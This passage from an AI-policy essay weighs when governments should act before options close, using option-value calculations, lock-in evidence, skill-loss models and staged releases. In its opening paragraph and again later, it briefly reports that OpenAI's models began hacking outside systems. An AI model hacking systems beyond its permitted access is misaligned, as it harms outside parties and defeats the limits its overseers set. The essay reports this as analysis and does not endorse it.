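On a stricter reading, "proactive" means having binding rules before the first serious incidents. By that standard, the window for cyber risks in the United States did close. Basu reports that OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems before the accord. By the same standard, the window for biological weapons may still be open. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the cyber risk is now plain and that biological risks may soon follow. By its own account, then, the company forecast fairly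 well when danger would appear, but that doesn't mean it was right about when action would come too late.

Amodei's essay also bears on whether the choice was open in the first place. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so binding rules could easily have missed the main dangers. He thinks openness was the right request at the time because it would produce the evidence needed for better laws later. He now also wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. He worries that government action so far is at least a year behind.

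His account closely fits Collingridge's dilemma, which he mentions. It also implies that "act within eighteen months" was good advice about learning but would have been doubtful advice about controls. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since rules that suit its existing practices would burden it less than they would burden some rivals.

### How often people undo a deployment

Claims about deployment are easier to check, because organisations have been adopting and dropping AI systems for years. The evidence on undoing adoption is good for switching from one supplier's model to another's, patchy for ending the use of AI for a particular job, and very thin for ending reliance on AI in general.

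Companies can change the language model behind a product fairly easily, often just by redirecting requests and adjusting their instructions. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that 11 per cent of the business teams it surveyed had switched supplier in the past year, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Although few teams switched, OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution.

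The two findings are compatible. At 11 per cent a year, about 16 per cent of teams would have switched over those eighteen months. Even if they had all left OpenAI, and every team spent the same amount, OpenAI would have lost 16 points of market share instead of 25. The rest must have come from new spending and from customers who divided their work between suppliers. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied a marketplace that sells access to many models. He found that applications commonly use several at once, and that new models win users quickly and their use levels off within weeks. Low switching among existing customers therefore does little to protect the leader while the market is growing this fast, but it might protect a leader much better once growth slows.

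Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Many were simple by today's standards. Some reversals took days and others took years. In August 2020 England's exam regulator abandoned an algorithm for awarding school grades four days after publishing the results, although some universities had filled their places by then. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud, about five years after the government had created its legal basis.

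Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income data to demand repayment of welfare benefits, ran for about four years. When the government abandoned it, ministers promised to refund about A$720 million to 373,000 people. The refunds would have been smaller if the scheme had stopped sooner, so reversal became more expensive over time. But the window for reversal stayed open, and the benefit of stopping grew as the harm from continuing increased.

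These cases can't give a cancellation rate, because nobody has counted how many such systems public bodies in those countries have adopted. If the total were 600, 61 cancellations would be about 10 per cent, and if it were 6,000, about 1 per cent. The known cancellations also lean towards scandals, because reporters don't cover contracts that quietly lapse. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses that include a category for retired systems. If the agencies fill them in consistently, researchers could use them to calculate a hazard rate.

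Companies often abandon AI projects at an early stage. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42 per cent of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 per cent a year before. Many of these were trials that had never gone into regular use, so the figures show that it is easy to stop before an organisation has rebuilt its work around a tool, but not how easy it is afterwards. The Swedish payments company Klarna had gone beyond trials, and said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Quality suffered, so in 2025 it began hiring people again, which it could do because plenty of workers still knew the job.

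### Models with no way back

Several papers from 2026 model a future in which people can't easily go back. They help identify which quantities matter, but their equations mostly assume that going back is difficult.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to human skill when people hand tasks to AI. Skill, *H*, runs from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks people delegate:

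*dH*/*dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

Skill grows through learning, which is faster when people practise more and already have some skill, and declines through forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more as AI's ability, *K*, rises further above their own. In simulations, skill stays high while *K* is below about 0.8 and collapses at around 0.85. Park and colleagues suggest that requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI would prevent much of the loss.

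The trap comes from *ε*, the small ability to learn from nothing, which the paper sets at 0.01. The paper puts the time to recover from near-zero skill at about 1/(*αε*). The learning rate it fits to school mathematics scores in 15 countries is *α* = 0.013, presumably per year, which gives about 7,700 years. But learning in the paper's equation speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation for a world where everybody stops using AI gives about 350 years to get back to half of full skill, or between 120 and 570 years across the paper's confidence interval for *α*. If *ε* were 0.1, it would take about 170 years.

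Even a recovery time of 120 years is hard to believe. Children start with no mathematics and learn a good deal in ten years because somebody teaches them. The equation leaves out teachers, textbooks and other groups who kept the skill. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and brought the training back about a decade later, when it began to worry about attacks on satellite navigation. Recovery would be much slower if everyone lost a skill at once, which is the case the model fits best.

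The model does not give a date either. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate *β* from four studies, each with a single observation of decline. For example, students did 17 per cent worse on an exam after four sessions with a chatbot, and doctors' success in finding precancerous growths fell by 21 per cent after 12 weeks with an AI assistant. At the fitted rates, if people delegated everything, students would lose half their skill in about 15 sessions, doctors in about 35 weeks and airline pilots in about 29 years. The rate fitted to school scores implies more than 170 years, but it is also doubtful because much of the fall in scores came between the tests of 2018 and 2022, on either side of the pandemic. None of the four studies measured how fast the skill came back.

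Park and colleagues measure *K* by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the threshold for *K* and this measure are both right, the window began to close three years before the paper appeared. The threshold ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 when they vary their assumptions, but even the highest value only moves the date from early 2023 to May 2024, when GPT-4o reached 0.94. A sceptic would say that test scores are a poor measure of whether people will hand over their work.

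Ercole (2026) has nearly the opposite worry in *The partial adoption trap*. He models doctors who can use an AI tool superficially, rebuild their way of working around it, or refuse it. An AI scribe that writes up consultations saves each doctor some time, but a clinic sees more patients only if enough doctors reorganise their appointments together. Superficial use benefits each doctor immediately, so the whole clinic can get stuck at that stage.

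Suppose reorganising costs a doctor 3 more than superficial use and brings 1 less in immediate benefit, so a doctor needs at least 4 from the shared gains for it to be worthwhile. If each doctor's share is worth 10 once effective adoption reaches half the clinic, with a superficial user counting as a fifth of a full one, the tipping point comes when roughly three-eighths of doctors have reorganised. If the hospital keeps most of the gains and a doctor's share is worth only 3, there is no tipping point, because reorganising is never worthwhile.

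Ercole also assumes that once a clinic has passed the threshold, even briefly, the cost of reorganising stays lower permanently because staff forget the old routines. A failed pilot would then make the next attempt easier. Irreversibility would help adoption, and an official who waits for a better moment would lose less than in Park's model. Ercole doesn't measure the cost before and after a failed pilot, though hospitals could collect that data.

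*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adapts Arthur's payoff to people who pass work to AI without checking it. Delegating becomes more attractive as others do it, because anyone who checks falls behind, but the quality of results falls as unchecked errors spread. The payoff is *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the outcome, *C* is the effort it takes, *n* is the number of people delegating and *r* is the gain from doing what others do.

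Whether this produces lock-in depends on which effect is larger. With *C* equal to 1, if each extra user adds 10 cents through *r* and costs 4 cents in quality, delegation gains 6 cents with every new user and can tip the market. If the quality cost is 15 cents instead, delegation becomes less attractive as it spreads. Hila accepts that the lock-in can become unstable when errors accumulate. Nobody has measured either number, so we can't yet tell from the model which case applies.

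### How each claim could be tested

The table matches the claims to the method most likely to test them.

| Claim | Method | Data needed | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms will defeat limits on computation (Barnett) | Growth calculation with error ranges | Computation needed for a fixed ability, measured yearly at several scales; the margin | Rates, partly. The margin, no |
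| Chips will spread too widely to track (Barnett) | Repeated surveys, like those of weed infestations | Chips by owner and place over several years; results of trial searches | For large data centres, mostly. For small or smuggled stocks, no |
| Nobody can prove that a dangerous model is gone (Barnett) | Trials in which one team hides copies and another looks for them | Detection rates against determined opponents | No |
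| AI laws will lock institutions in (CFG) | Hazard rates for laws; comparison of narrowly passed and narrowly failed bills | Passage, amendment and repeal dates, including failed bills | The records do, but they cover too few years |
| AI could enforce institutions indefinitely (MacAskill) | Experiments on whether AI systems keep to fixed rules through retraining and attack | Rates of drift over many rounds | Only for short periods; historical data may not apply |
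| Governments had to act by April 2026 (Anthropic) | Scoring against a definition of "too late" fixed in advance | The definition, and a record of laws and incidents | The record does. The definition was never fixed |
| Customers will get stuck with one AI supplier | Switching-cost estimates that use price changes and outages | Each customer's use of every supplier over time | Yes, but companies hold most of them |
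| Public bodies can't drop AI systems | Hazard rates | Start and end dates for every system, including quiet retirements | For cancelled systems, partly. For the rest, only in some inventories |
| People will lose skills for good (Park and colleagues) | Randomised removal of the tool, with long follow-up | Skill before, during and well after use | For the decline, yes. For the recovery, hardly any |
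| Clinics will stall at superficial use (Ercole) | Staggered introduction across similar clinics | Costs and working patterns before and after each attempt | No |
| Unchecked delegation will reinforce itself (Hila) | Laboratory adoption games with rising error rates | Payoffs at different levels of delegation | No |

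## How accurate an estimate a decision needs

Few of the AI claims come with the data needed to estimate when a window will close, but they may not need it. A government choosing between acting now and waiting only has to know whether the chance of the window closing while it waits is above or below a threshold. Economists can calculate that threshold, starting from the value of keeping the choice open.

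### What an irreversible step costs

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step has an extra drawback if people will learn more later. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

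Suppose the road is worth 110, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 180 or 20, with equal odds. The forest's average value is 100, so a planner using averages builds the road. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value will keep it if it is worth 180 and build if it is worth 20, which gives an average of 145. Waiting is therefore worth 35 more than building now, minus whatever the delay costs. This 35 is the *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. If *F* is the value of the forest and *R* the value of the road,

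option value = average of max(*F*, *R*) − max(average *F*, *R*)

Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value is never negative, because a planner who learns nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway.

The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* stresses that waiting has no option value if nothing can be learned in the meantime. The OECD also found few attempts to measure option value. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

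Option value can also favour early action, because doing nothing may be irreversible too. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) analyses a pollution policy that costs $2 billion. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years it will do either $10 or $30. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy at once, for a gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years is slightly better, but small changes to the assumptions make immediate adoption the better choice.

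| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost by dropping the policy | Act now | $98 million |

In the third row, surprisingly, a worse worst case strengthens the argument for waiting. If damage turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy after ten years anyway, so the gain from waiting comes from cases where damage turns out to be low. This reasoning holds only if the policy still works after ten years. The pollution in Pindyck's model builds up gradually, whereas a closing-window argument assumes that the government may not be able to make the choice later.

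### The threshold

Suppose that acting now costs 10 and that there is a 20 per cent chance the action will prove necessary. If it does and the window is still open, acting later also costs 10. If the window has closed, the loss is 200. Let *p* be the chance that it closes before the government finds out whether it needs to act. The average cost of waiting is

0.2 × [(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 200] = 2 + 38*p*

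This exceeds 10, the cost of acting now, when *p* is more than 8/38, or about 21 per cent.

An estimate that *p* lies between 30 and 90 per cent is very imprecise but good enough to decide on, because acting now is better throughout the range. More research on *p* would therefore be worth nothing. With an estimate of 5 to 50 per cent, the better choice depends on where in the range *p* lies. If every value is equally likely, the average is 27.5 per cent and the government should act, but it might regret doing so. Knowing *p* exactly would save it about 1.1 on average, so it should pay up to about a tenth of the cost of acting for a perfect estimate, and less for an imperfect one, provided the research takes little time.

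In general, the threshold is *C*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(*L* − *C*)], where *C* is the cost of acting, *L* is the loss and *q* is the chance of needing to act. The table shows the threshold when *q* is 20 per cent.

| Cost of acting | Loss of 50 | Loss of 200 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 21% | 4% |
| 40 | Never worth it | 100% | 17% |

Research on when a window will close is most useful when the loss from missing it is between five and a hundred times the cost of acting now. If the loss is no more than five times the cost, acting now is never better, even if the window is certain to close. If it is a hundred times the cost, any serious chance of closure is enough to justify acting now.

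The chance of needing to act, *q*, matters just as much, and studying the window doesn't reveal it. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 200, the threshold is 5 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, 47 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent, and 100 per cent if *q* is 5 per cent. Two people who agree about when a window will close can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act.

The relevant *p* is the chance that the window closes before the government can decide again with better knowledge. If a window has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, the chance is 19 per cent over two years and 27 per cent over three. In the original example, the government should wait if it will know enough in two years, but act now if it needs three. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a teaching text, similarly concludes that in climate policy fast learning and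 slow change favour waiting, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action.

### When nobody can see the point of no return

If a government knew a year in advance that a window would close, it could safely wait until then to act. Without that warning, waiting three years in the example above means accepting a 27 per cent chance of being too late. That is the best argument for the conservative approach Barnett recommends on AI.

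One reply is that early rules can lock in too. *Radical Optionality* argues that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, citing the 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. That example shows a rule missing its target more than doing lasting harm. But the economist Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility make policies hard to undo, and that this often affects the best timing more than irreversible environmental damage does. If an unnecessary rule stays in force and costs another 10, acting now costs 18 on average, and the threshold rises from 21 to 42 per cent.

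Early rules may also fail because nobody knows enough to write them well, which was Collingridge's worry. If a rule made now has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the threshold rises to 32 per cent.

Another objection is that a large enough loss can justify anything. If the loss is a million, the threshold falls to about 1 in 25,000, and none of the methods in the earlier sections could establish whether the real chance is above or below that. *Radical Optionality* comes close to this reasoning. It says governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for transformative AI, because even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over". That requires success to be worth 20,000 times the cost, which the essay would need to show for each measure. The argument covers only public money, though, and the essay treats harm to innovation as a separate and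 serious problem. It also points out that AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, so delaying AI could also cause an enormous loss. With enormous losses possible on both sides, the decision depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Third, warnings may lose credibility after several deadlines have expired. This matters more when the next warning concerns a larger loss. Suppose each unnecessary action makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed the next warning, and the next window has a 40 per cent chance of closing. If the next warning also concerns a loss of 200, the threshold for acting on the first warning rises only from 21 to 23 per cent. If it concerns a loss of 2,000, the threshold rises to 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that advocates should be wary of losing public trust over minor windows.

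### Models of regulating AI

A few economists have built models in which society learns about AI's dangers while deciding how fast to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

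Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In the paper's example, the chance starts at 20 per cent, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

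Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 per cent. The faster technology deserves more caution because its potential damage grows faster too, and because most of its benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay loses little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

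The timetable is less sensitive to the chance of disaster than one might expect. In the 2.6 per cent case, lowering that chance from 20 to 10 per cent in the paper's formula brings full adoption forward from about year 43 to about year 32. Nobody knows the true chance, but the advice is to go slowly at either value.

The model depends much more on its assumption that society becomes better informed over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they admit that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk. If people learn only by using AI, they learn nothing during a pause, and the pause has no option value.

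In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator updates as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it is probably responding to bad news that would worry the public too, so the regulator doesn't need to intervene. Among the policies with the best worst-case result, the cap is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

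The regulator doesn't need to know how the firm learns, which is an advantage. But the right cap is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology, and finding that path requires estimating the technology's benefits and dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits and how to enforce them.

They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems that summer. Hindsight is also a poor test of such advice. In the example with the 21 per cent threshold, acting now can be the right choice even though it proves unnecessary four times out of five.

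### Keeping the window open longer

Instead of predicting when a window will close, a government can try to keep it open or make its own choices easier to undo.

*Radical Optionality* recommends building the capacity to regulate before writing the rules, and the numbers above can be used to estimate what that is worth. Suppose the window has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, the government will know in three years whether it needs to act, and any rule takes three years to put into effect unless the capacity already exists. Committing fully now costs 20.8 on average, and waiting three years without preparing costs 20.2. Spending 1 on capacity now and deciding in three years costs 13.3 in total. Preparing would still cost less than waiting without preparing if the capacity cost 7 instead of 1.

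A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. As Pindyck's last row shows, being able to recover most of a policy's cost favours adopting it now. In the threshold example, recovering half the cost of an unnecessary rule lowers the threshold from 21 to 11 per cent. But laws with sunset clauses don't always expire. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 as planned, but in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that had been due to expire. A temporary policy can also have permanent effects. Cabral and Kretschmer describe a method of pest control that the US Department of Agriculture sponsored for a limited time and that farmers kept using afterwards, though it was probably the best one. Companies may also put off investing to comply with a rule they expect to expire, which makes the rule cheaper to drop but less effective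 while it lasts.

Interoperability rules make products from different suppliers work together, which directly reduces the cost of switching. The evidence for them is better, because telephone prices fell after regulators let customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers. Such rules could help customers who might get stuck with one AI supplier, but they would do nothing about a dangerous model that somebody has already copied.

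In a staged release, a developer or regulator lets a few people use a technology before everybody does. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a simple version, which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date, can improve on no regulation whenever firms ignore part of the harm they cause. The regulator has to know which sectors are low-risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for companies. A limited pilot lets a firm learn how to use AI before making a larger commitment, but it keeps a choice open only if the firm can really walk away and its possible losses are limited.

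OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for misuse, and reported no strong evidence of it. In August, before the largest version came out, two graduate students released a copy of it that they had trained themselves. After that, OpenAI could not have kept a model of that size out of public hands.
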